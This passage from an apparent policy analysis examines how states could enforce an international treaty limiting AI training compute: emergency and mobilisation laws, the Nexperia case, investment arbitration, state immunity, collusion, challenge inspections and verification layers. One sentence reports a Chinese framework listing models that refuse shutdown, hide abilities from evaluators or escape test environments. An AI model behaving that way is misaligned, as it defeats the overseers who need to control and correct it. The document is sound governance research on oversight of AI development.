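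China's binding AI rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must apply to the internet regulator for a security assessment (Library of Congress, 2023). Regulators may inspect the provider's training data and algorithms, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

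The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that these duties also cover training, but only because the company serves the public. A developer that only publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may not clearly be providing a service. A company that kept a powerful model for its own use would fall outside the rules.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, covers more dangers, including models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators or break out of test environments. It also lists chips and computing centres as a source of risk, mainly because faults and back doors could let somebody steal a model or hijack a training run. The framework is only guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives outside evaluators no legal right to follow a model's training. China is drafting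 a mandatory safety standard for AI agents but has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Beijing would have to use other laws to switch chips off or take them. Chinese law distinguishes requisition, in which the state uses property and then gives it back, from expropriation, in which the state becomes the owner. The 2007 text in the National Health Commission's *Emergency Response Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2019) lets governments take over property in an emergency. They must return it promptly afterwards and pay compensation, so this is requisition, although the English version calls it "expropriation". A 2024 revision kept this power. Officials could use it to take over a data centre whose model was attacking hospitals, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent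 limit on training.

The revised National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 1 October 2026, goes further. 党建网, a Communist Party website, carries the text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The Standing Committee of China's legislature may order full or partial mobilisation when something threatens the country's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests". If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the government and the Central Military Commission may act at once and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. Even in peacetime, organisations must give accurate and complete data to officials who survey the country's mobilisation potential, so a survey of computing power could serve as a register of chips.

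The old version of the law allowed only requisition. The new one adds expropriation, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, which quotes a Taiwanese security specialist who thinks it could apply to foreign-owned firms in China. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, believes Beijing could use it short of war. Neither is a neutral reader of Chinese law, but the phrase "development interests" is broad enough to support both readings. A summary in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, *China își pune economia pe picior de război* (2026), adds that homes and personal belongings are exempt, that the state must compensate owners for damage, and that anyone who refuses an order risks fines, forced compliance or detention.

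A mobilisation law is an odd tool for an AI treaty, since its purpose is to turn economic strength into military strength. The American Defense Production Act has a similar drawback, but an American owner would have some hope of overturning a doubtful order in court, whereas Chinese judges are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party.

### How Beijing gives orders in practice

Chinese officials often don't need to cite a law to give orders. In November 2025, Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* relayed a Reuters report that state-funded data centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign AI chips already installed and cancel orders for more. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the guidance could affect a large share of them. Reuters'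 sources did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces, and Tom's Hardware's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers* noted that nobody had published the directive.

Two months later, officials told some technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips only when "necessary", without defining the word. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests that the vagueness was deliberate, because it let Beijing loosen the restriction later.

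An order to remove installed chips from a building is harsher than MIRI's relocation rule, which would let owners keep using their chips remotely. If the reports are right, Beijing gave such an order through private instructions.

State ownership makes it easier for China to direct its companies. The central government owns China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, which run large cloud businesses. State-backed investors are the largest shareholders in SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer. Huawei and Alibaba are private, but Chinese company law obliges firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and state-backed funds have bought 1% stakes, sometimes with a board seat, in subsidiaries of internet companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A party secretary or a state-appointed director can change a company's plans without a regulator's order.

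So foreign governments can read the statutes, but they cannot see most of the instructions or whether a company received an exception. Sometimes they learn about the chips by luck. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) mentions an October report that linked China Telecom to 32 advanced Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China. The evidence came from a monitoring tool left exposed on the internet.

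### The European Union's rules on models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

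Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, a far better deterrent than the American fines for obstructing a chemical inspection.

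But the Act regulates models on the market. It exempts research and development before a model's release, and anything that serves only military, defence or national security purposes. A company that trained a model in Germany and used it only to speed up its own research could argue that it had never placed the model on the market. A cloud provider that only rented out the chips would have none of these duties.

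A separate European rule requires data centre operators with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and other figures every year, unless the site serves only defence or civil protection. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the threshold is roughly 390 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month at the speed MIRI assumes. The reports do not cover the number of chips or what they compute, but they would be a useful starting point for a European register of chips.

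The EU's crisis powers would help much less. Under the 2023 Chips Act, the member states' governments can declare a semiconductor crisis on the Commission's proposal. The Commission may then send chip makers "priority-rated orders", which they must fill before their other contracts. These orders can go only to factories with a special status under the Act and to companies that accepted this condition when they took public money. The orders are meant to supply hospitals, power grids and other critical users during a shortage, so they could not stop anyone from using chips. To switch chips off, the EU would have to pass a new law or leave the job to its member states.

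### The Dutch order to Nexperia

The Netherlands has shown how fast a member state can act. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes cheap chips for cars and other products, has belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2019. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a rarely used emergency law from 1952. The order barred Nexperia for a year from moving parts of the company, dismissing executives or taking certain other decisions without the government's permission.

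The order did not interfere with production or ownership. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, a legal blog post, points out that the Act was written for war, the threat of war and related "extraordinary circumstances", a term the Act does not define. The ministry seemed to accept that no emergency had begun and called the order a precaution. A minister who feared an AI disaster might use the same law against a data centre, but the law is meant to keep goods available, so it is poorly suited to shutting one down.

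Nexperia itself went to a specialised company court in Amsterdam the next day. By 7 October the court had suspended Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Nexperia's Chinese owner Wingtech, as a director and transferred all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia to an administrator, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). China then barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain products, which disrupted European car production. On 19 November the minister suspended the order, calling this "a show of goodwill", according to Calatayud and Kirby's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*.

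Wingtech did not regain control, because the court's measures were separate from the minister's. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia. Zhang remained suspended and the shares stayed with the administrator, according to the Dutch judiciary's notice, *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber*. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

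### The Gulf, Malaysia and Singapore

A country that hosts foreign companies' data centres controls the land, the permits and usually the electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and later began allotting limited capacity through competitive applications, so it could easily make inspection a condition of future approvals. Its law also lets the government requisition private property for defence, with compensation. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship powerful American AI chips, which gives it some control over their movement. Under the Malaysian constitution, the state must pay adequate compensation if it takes property.

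In the Gulf, the state often owns the company that owns the chips. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the country's main AI company. The chairman of G42, Humain's counterpart in the United Arab Emirates, is the Emirati national security adviser. A government order to such a company would be close to an internal decision.

G42 and Humain have both accepted conditions in exchange for American technology. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed an assurance agreement that their governments helped shape. G42 also removed Chinese equipment from its systems. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or the equivalent, subject to security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, 35,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours.

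These assurances show that governments and companies will accept foreign conditions on chips if the reward is large enough. But the reports go to the US government, and the conditions are mostly meant to keep the technology from China. An international inspectorate could see the same records only if the owners consented or a new Saudi or Emirati law required them to share the records.

Host states also depend on whoever sells them chips. After the United States extended its licence rules to overseas data centres in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* adds that banks stopped extending about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to serve ByteDance. A host state that stayed out of an AI agreement could therefore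 lose access to chips and credit if the United States belonged to it.

### When a foreigner owns the chips

A foreign owner may be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty, which a domestic owner cannot do. These treaties are usually between two countries, and each promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. The investor can bring the claim directly against the host government, usually before three arbitrators, without its own government's support. A tribunal normally awards money instead of cancelling the order, so a treaty claim would make a shutdown more expensive without preventing it.

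Protection depends on the owner's nationality. The United States has no such treaty with China, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, although its trade agreement with Singapore includes similar rights. An American cloud company could sometimes qualify for protection by holding its chips through a subsidiary in a country with a suitable treaty.

A host government can expropriate an investor's property indirectly, without taking ownership, by depriving the investor of most of the use or control of it. LexBlog's *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (2026) relies on *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), in which an American company won about $16.7 million after local authorities stopped it from operating a waste landfill that the federal government had approved. On this view, the Dutch intervention was expropriation because Wingtech lost the power to manage Nexperia.

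Wolters Kluwer's post is more doubtful. It covers only the minister's order and whether that order substantially deprived Wingtech of control. When the post appeared, the minister had not used the order to block any decision, so the loss was hypothetical. According to the post, a claim of unfair treatment is more plausible but also hard to win, because a tribunal would look for something like bad faith or a blatant disregard of the law.

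By this test, an AI agreement that capped training but let owners keep running existing models would probably not be expropriation. A shutdown with no time limit, which MIRI's draft allows when inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, comes much closer to it.

#### The public-welfare defence

Governments can also defend a regulation by arguing that it protects the public. The best-known statement of this defence comes from *Methanex v. United States* (2005). California had banned a petrol additive that was polluting its drinking water, and Methanex, a Canadian company that made one of the ingredients, claimed about $970 million. The tribunal rejected the claim, holding that a government does not normally owe compensation for a rule that serves a public purpose, does not discriminate and follows due process.

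The tribunal made an exception for governments that had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. This matters for host states that compete for data centres. If a government has promised not to regulate a cloud company's operations for 20 years, the company could use that promise to challenge a later AI law.

The defence is much weaker when the state takes the property for itself. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), Costa Rica had expropriated land for a nature reserve, and the tribunal held that the environmental purpose did not affect the duty to compensate the owner. A government that pooled foreign-owned chips under an international body should therefore expect to pay their market value.

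A limit on all chips above a threshold would fit the defence well, and a signed agreement would help show a genuine public purpose. An order against one Chinese-owned company would be harder to defend. The treaty between China and the Netherlands also has no national security exception, so the Dutch government might have to plead necessity and show that the order was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger.

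#### What Wingtech is claiming

Wingtech has notified the Netherlands of a claim under that treaty and says that it and its investors lost more than $8 billion. The Dutch lawyer Onno Hennis doubts that Wingtech will receive the full amount. He argues in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* that expropriation is hard to prove and that the court's measures may have caused more of the damage than the minister's order. His point about the order is a good one, but the Netherlands may still be liable for the court's measures, because international law treats a country's courts as part of the state.

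Wingtech has also sued Nexperia in the Chinese province of Guangdong for about $1.2 billion under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies claim damages from anyone who helps enforce a foreign government's "discriminatory" measures against them. Orrick describes an earlier case under this law in which a court seized a foreign company's ship, and the parties settled 39 days after the lawsuit began.

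This law could subject a cloud provider to conflicting demands from two governments. If a Dutch regulator ordered the provider to disconnect a Chinese developer and the provider obeyed, the developer could sue it in China and perhaps seize its assets there. An AI agreement could prevent this if its Parties promised not to treat measures it requires as discriminatory or as breaches of their investment treaties. The promise would not bind investors from countries that had not joined.

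### Chips that belong to a foreign government

State immunity protects a foreign government and its property from another country's courts. Most major powers now limit it to governmental activities. The United States has done so by statute since 1976. China used to insist on nearly complete immunity but has allowed lawsuits over foreign states' commercial activities since January 2024.

If Humain rented out chips in a French data centre, it would be running a commercial business and would have to follow French law like any other cloud provider. A French court could probably enforce a fine against the chips. If the Saudi interior ministry used the same chips to analyse intelligence, the chips would probably be immune from such enforcement. A foreign armed force's chips would have even stronger protection.

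The same chips can do governmental and non-governmental work in one day, and the foreign government could declare the work governmental and refuse to prove it. National security exclusions create a similar loophole, but the host state might be unable to close this one.

Some governments are considering putting this protection in writing. Estonia keeps copies of its state data at a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, and the two countries have agreed to treat the site much like diplomatic premises. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments' data centres on Saudi soil operate under their own laws. If such a site contained thousands of AI chips, Saudi officials could not inspect it without the foreign government's permission.

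The simplest answer is for each Party to an AI agreement to waive immunity for any chips above the threshold that it owns in another Party's territory. Each Party would also promise not to host data embassies for states that refuse inspection. A government might still refuse to waive immunity for military computing.

### How to include Taiwan

An agreement that follows each chip from the factory needs the cooperation of Taiwan, where TSMC is based. But China claims Taiwan as its territory and would not accept it as a Party. The IAEA faced the same problem in 1971, when the People's Republic of China took over China's seat at the United Nations. That December, the agency stopped recognising the government in Taipei. It has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency, and it describes its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental.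 Beijing has tolerated this arrangement for more than 50 years.

The arrangement has worked largely because of American pressure. Taiwan depended on the United States for nuclear fuel and defence. Inspections alone had not ended Taiwan's secret weapons programme when, in January 1988, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States with evidence of it. The US government then made Taiwan close the reactor involved.

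A chip agreement could take the same form, as MIRI suggests. Taiwan would sign it with the inspectorate and the United States, and Taiwan's legislature would pass the law binding TSMC. The United States would have similar influence because TSMC's factories use American technology.

Inspection would be harder to accept than in the nuclear case. MIRI's draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors because neither country would trust the other's, but Taiwan would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials into factories it considers part of its security. Inspectors from other countries would be a better choice. The draft also requires production to stop wherever monitoring fails, so China could use a dispute over monitoring to close Taiwan's most important industry if it had a veto in the Executive Council. Taiwan would need a guarantee that production would stop only after a technical finding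 that it could appeal.

### Speed and trust

The estimates below are rough, and they assume that the government wants to act.

| Government | Quickest way to stop a training run | Likely time | What other governments would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Private instruction, or emergency requisition | Days | Perhaps nothing |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Instruction to a state-linked chip owner | Days | What American suppliers report |
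| Netherlands | Emergency law from 1952, on doubtful grounds | Days | Court rulings and letters to parliament |
| Singapore, Malaysia | Conditions on permits and electricity | Weeks or months | Published rules, and some import data |
| EU institutions | New legislation | Years | The whole legislative process |

Because the Chinese government can act quickly, the other Parties would find it easier to hold it responsible for a forbidden training run in a Chinese data centre. It couldn't plausibly blame a slow legislature or a hostile judge.

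But a government that can stop a run with a telephone call can also restart it with one, exempt a favoured company, or run a secret project of its own. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably see what other states are computing, so they need each other's cooperation to verify compliance. Issuing orders quickly does not solve this problem. Even an order made in good faith can be short-lived. The Netherlands suspended its own order after 50 days of trouble with China.

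The slower systems leave more evidence. The Amsterdam court's ruling on Nexperia disclosed a Dutch foreign ministry report that American officials had indicated months earlier that Zhang would probably have to go if the company was to avoid new export restrictions. The disclosure embarrassed the Dutch government but let outsiders check why it had acted. Nobody outside China can check the reasons for the instruction to remove foreign chips. An AI agreement should therefore require every Party to publish its orders to chip owners, with trade secrets removed, and let inspectors confirm at the data centre that the owners have obeyed.

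## Collusion between a government and its own firms

Every way of reaching private companies depends on a state at some point, because the state writes the law, forwards the declarations and lets the inspectors in. If a forbidden model would strengthen that state's armed forces or economy, the government responsible for policing the developer would gain from the violation. Publishing every order to a chip owner would let other Parties check whether the owner obeyed, but it would not help if the government had privately told the owner to ignore the order.

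In the earlier example, a penalty of 6 made two American developers hold back, but only because the government collected it. A government that wanted X's new model could decline to open a case, or fine X and then award it a contract worth more than the fine. Declarations have a similar weakness. The OPCW's routine inspectors visit only declared plants, so if a company and its national authority agree not to declare a plant, no routine inspection will find it.

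### Ordering, tolerating and failing to notice

Suppose an intelligence service discovers an undeclared data centre in country A, where a private developer has trained a model above the agreed limit. A's government may have ordered the training run, found out about it and kept quiet, or known nothing. These cases look much the same from abroad, and the government will probably claim ignorance in all three.

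West Germany had trouble showing that it had not colluded with Imhausen-Chemie, a German company that helped Libya build a poison gas plant at Rabta in the 1980s. Libya called the plant a pharmaceutical factory. When American newspapers reported the company's role around the start of 1989, the West German government first said it had no evidence. It later told parliament that officials had been receiving warnings for years. A court jailed the head of the company in 1990. Probably the government did not want the plant built and its officials were merely slow to act against an exporter, but other governments could not be sure of that.

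International law treats the three cases differently. The usual rules come from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, and appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). They are not a treaty, but courts often apply them as customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, even if the conduct was legal under the state's own law. A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to the state, but there are exceptions.

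| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any organ of the state | A ministry trains a forbidden model itself |
| 5 | A body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A private auditor with legal power to certify data centres signs a false certificate |
| 7 | Such bodies and officials, even when they disobey instructions | A bribed official in the national authority files a false declaration |
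| 8 | Anyone acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A developer trains a model because a minister told it to |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | The government defends the run and takes over the model |

Article 8 matters most for collusion, and its conditions are the hardest to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because it lacked effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a government could own a developer, subsidise it and buy its models without being responsible for a particular training run. The Commission's commentary also says that state ownership is not enough. Other Parties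 would need evidence of an instruction, and governments that direct their companies privately leave little such evidence.

Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct that it adopts after the event. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders had approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, the court treated the occupation as Iran's own act.

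#### Due diligence

A government that merely tolerates a violation is responsible for its own failure to act. The usual standard is due diligence, a duty to make reasonable efforts to stop others from causing harm. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion, which says a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private companies' emissions.

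Deep-sea mining is a closer parallel to an AI agreement. A private company may explore the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and that state must "ensure" that the company follows the rules. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided that "ensure" requires the state to make its best efforts, not to guarantee that the company complies, and that riskier activities require more care. A sponsoring state that has adequate laws and enforces them is not liable merely because the company broke them.

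MIRI's draft also says that each Party "ensures" that its chips are in declared facilities. If a tribunal read the word in the same way, a government with a good law and competent inspectors would probably not breach the agreement by overlooking a hidden cluster. This seems fair to honest governments, but a dishonest one could claim to have overlooked a cluster it knew about. The draft is stricter about forbidden training runs that a Party discovers, which it must report to the inspectorate and halt.

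Accusers would then have to prove that the government knew what its firms were doing. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice held that control of territory does not by itself prove that a state knew what was happening there. But it allowed accusers to rely more freely on inference, because it is hard to gather evidence on another state's territory. Albania had watched the channel closely, so the court concluded that it must have known about the mines.

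Whether a government ordered a violation or only tolerated it can also affect the remedy. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica, because it had not directed the killers, but had breached its duty to prevent the genocide. The court awarded no compensation for that breach because it could not establish that Serbia's efforts would have averted the killings. A government that ignored a banned training run could likewise argue that the developer would have gone ahead anyway.

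An AI agreement could avoid some of these arguments by setting its own rules, since the 2001 articles give way to more specific rules. It could hold a Party responsible for any forbidden run at a site that draws more than, say, 10 megawatts (MW), whether or not officials knew about it. A site that large needs a lot of electricity and usually permits, so a government's claim of ignorance would be hard to believe. Due diligence could remain the standard for smaller sites.

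### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. In between, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat did make some of these, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, said it employed more than 30,000 people.

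The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. A member country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government could not prove otherwise.

Western governments learned much more in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied that there was a weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military sites, and Russian officials went to plants owned by the American drug company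 Pfizer. The visits stopped after 1994, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

An AI equivalent might be a developer with real customers that also trained a secret model for its defence ministry. It would need far fewer people than Biopreparat, so it would have fewer potential defectors. Scher and colleagues cite an industry executive who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a very large computing budget.

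### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to account for reactor fuel. During the same period, Iraqi scientists elsewhere on the site were secretly working for the government on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors to any site. That June, a defector's information and American satellite images helped inspectors find lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a military site. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed the lorries. In July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme, and the IAEA's board found that it had broken its safeguards agreement.

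The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but had little means of checking whether it was complete. Later reforms tried to fix this. In February 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites and use information from governments, including their intelligence services. The agency also began taking environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared nuclear work. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

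North Korea soon showed the limits of special inspections. In February 1993 the IAEA, relying partly on American satellite images, demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and the next month announced that it would leave the treaty. The refusal kept inspectors out, but it gave other governments reason to suspect that North Korea was hiding something.

Both the Soviet and the Iraqi programmes belonged to the state. A private AI company has shareholders, foreign customers and staff who can resign, so it might find it harder to keep a secret. But its government could make false declarations just as easily. In both the Soviet and the Iraqi cases, a defector did more than routine inspection to expose the programme.

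### Who can stop a challenge inspection

Challenge inspections are meant to find what countries leave out of their declarations. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any Party demand an inspection anywhere on another Party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused may not vote. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both countries sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote against it.

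MIRI's draft says it models its challenge inspections on the convention's, but it reverses the voting rule by requiring the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. If the United States suspected a secret training run in China, it would need China's consent to inspect the site, and vice versa.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
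| Council's role | The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of members oppose it | The inspection needs consensus |
| Vote of the accused state | None | A veto, if it sits on the council |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection |
| Inspectors | No nationals of the accuser or the accused | Both the accuser and the accused must approve them |
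| Checks on people and vehicles leaving | Some vehicles, but not people or their private cars | Both people and vehicles |
| Annual limit | None | 20 in any Party's territory |

Some of MIRI's changes are improvements. According to FAS's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, chemical inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive, and a government may have five days before it has to let them into a site. MIRI's limit of a day is much better for AI, because a developer can stop a training run and delete its records far faster than anyone could remove a chemical plant.

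The veto does more harm than the shorter deadline does good. Either power could also use it to protect an ally, and every new member of the council would add another veto. Since the council needs consensus for its other decisions too, an accused member could probably block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council gave Biopreparat the same protection.

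Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government may cover sensitive equipment and protect its national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way. A government that refuses to do so is in breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could also treat refusal to cooperate as a violation and as grounds for presuming a more serious one. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a council member could block an inspection without violating the agreement.

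The argument for MIRI's veto rule is that neither power is likely to sign an agreement that lets other countries send inspectors into its most secret sites. Drafters could instead give each power a fixed number of inspections that the other could not refuse. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked this way, at first allowing each side 20 short-notice inspections a year without a council's approval. Those inspections covered only listed sites, so extending them to suspected sites would be a bigger concession. MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year would already prevent harassment, so the veto seems unnecessary for that purpose.

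#### Why nobody has used them

Even with a favourable voting rule, no state has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical convention since 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The paper also lists practical obstacles. By the end of May 2025, 51 Parties had not said where an inspection team could enter their country, and 107 had sent no information about the radio frequencies that inspectors could use.

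Syria was an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, but other governments kept accusing it of chemical attacks. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France launched missiles at Syrian sites that they linked to the programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough to choose targets, a question raised by the disarmament expert Paul Walker. One possible reason is that a request reveals what the accuser knows, and an inspection that finds nothing would help the accused.

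The OPCW had other missions in Syria, and its inspectors had been going there for more than ten years, but much of the evidence came out only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In August 2025 chemical weapons experts from the former regime told the OPCW about undeclared items at one site. Inspectors visited it after the new government supplied security information in January 2026. UN disarmament official Adedeji Ebo told the Security Council that more than a hundred sites besides the declared ones may have been involved in the old government's programme, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

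### What American and Chinese verification adds

If the United States or China blocked an inspection under MIRI's draft, the other would still have its own sources of information. Each would run its own verification effort using its intelligence agencies, and the inspectorate would have to give both countries everything it received, unfiltered. Parties would also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, or deliberately hide things from them.

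These arrangements are strongest at declared sites, where inspectors from both countries must approve every reportable training run. If an American company and an American official agreed on a false account of such a run, they would also have to deceive the Chinese inspectors, who would have good reason to be suspicious. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent safeguard, because it bars the accusing country's nationals from challenge inspection teams.

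Intelligence about undeclared sites is harder for other countries to trust. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq with intelligence about weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Agencies may also refuse to reveal evidence that would expose an informant. A third country would therefore have to decide which power to believe, and either power could overrule the inspectorate. If both powers preferred to overlook each other's violations, no other Party could force an inspection.

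### Which checks work without an honest government

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that use devices and three that depend on people. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | What it needs from the host government |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they compute | Permission to use suitable chips, whose maker all sides must trust |
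| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Permission to attach devices that all sides have checked |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors test whether declared work accounts for a data centre's full computing capacity | Permission to install sensors, and usually a secure cluster for rerunning work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Insiders report what they know | Some restraint towards informants and their families |
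| Interviews | Inspectors notice inconsistent accounts | Access to staff who can speak freely |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Nothing |

Only national intelligence can work without the host government's help. Baker and colleagues say a state may be able to do this alone, although outsiders would find the results harder to check.

The devices require the government's permission but do not rely on its honesty. If American and Chinese engineers had both checked and sealed a network tap, a government would have trouble removing it unnoticed. However, Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around all three kinds of device until much more research has been done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people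 are.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is reasonable if a company is cheating alone but less so if its government is helping. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 40% chance of exposing a violation. If the layers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If the government can disable the five that need its cooperation, only intelligence is left, and the chance of escaping detection rises to 60%.

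How much protection remains depends on who is helping the developer:

| Gap | Who would have to cooperate | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden run in a declared data centre | The operator, and officials who vouch for it | Foreign inspectors on site, with taps and sensors |
| Chips missing from the register | Sellers or owners, and officials who accept their figures | Comparing the register with factory and sales records held abroad |
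| Forbidden work at a military site | The armed forces and their contractor | Measuring power and network traffic from outside, as well as limited access |
| An undeclared data centre | The owner, builders and electricity supplier, and perhaps officials | Satellites, informants and a challenge inspection that the host cannot veto |

Sales records are more useful when they are held in another country. Washington can ask Nvidia what it sold to Chinese buyers, but it cannot force Huawei to disclose its sales. Neither company's records list smuggled chips under their real owner. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably been smuggled into China by 2025. A government that knew where these chips were could plausibly deny it, since smugglers hide their customers from everyone.

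### How much capacity could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware agreement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that finding hidden chips will fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can cut the power to a site they know about, and governments can watch or close the few factories that make advanced chips, but neither measure works on a data centre that inspectors haven't found.

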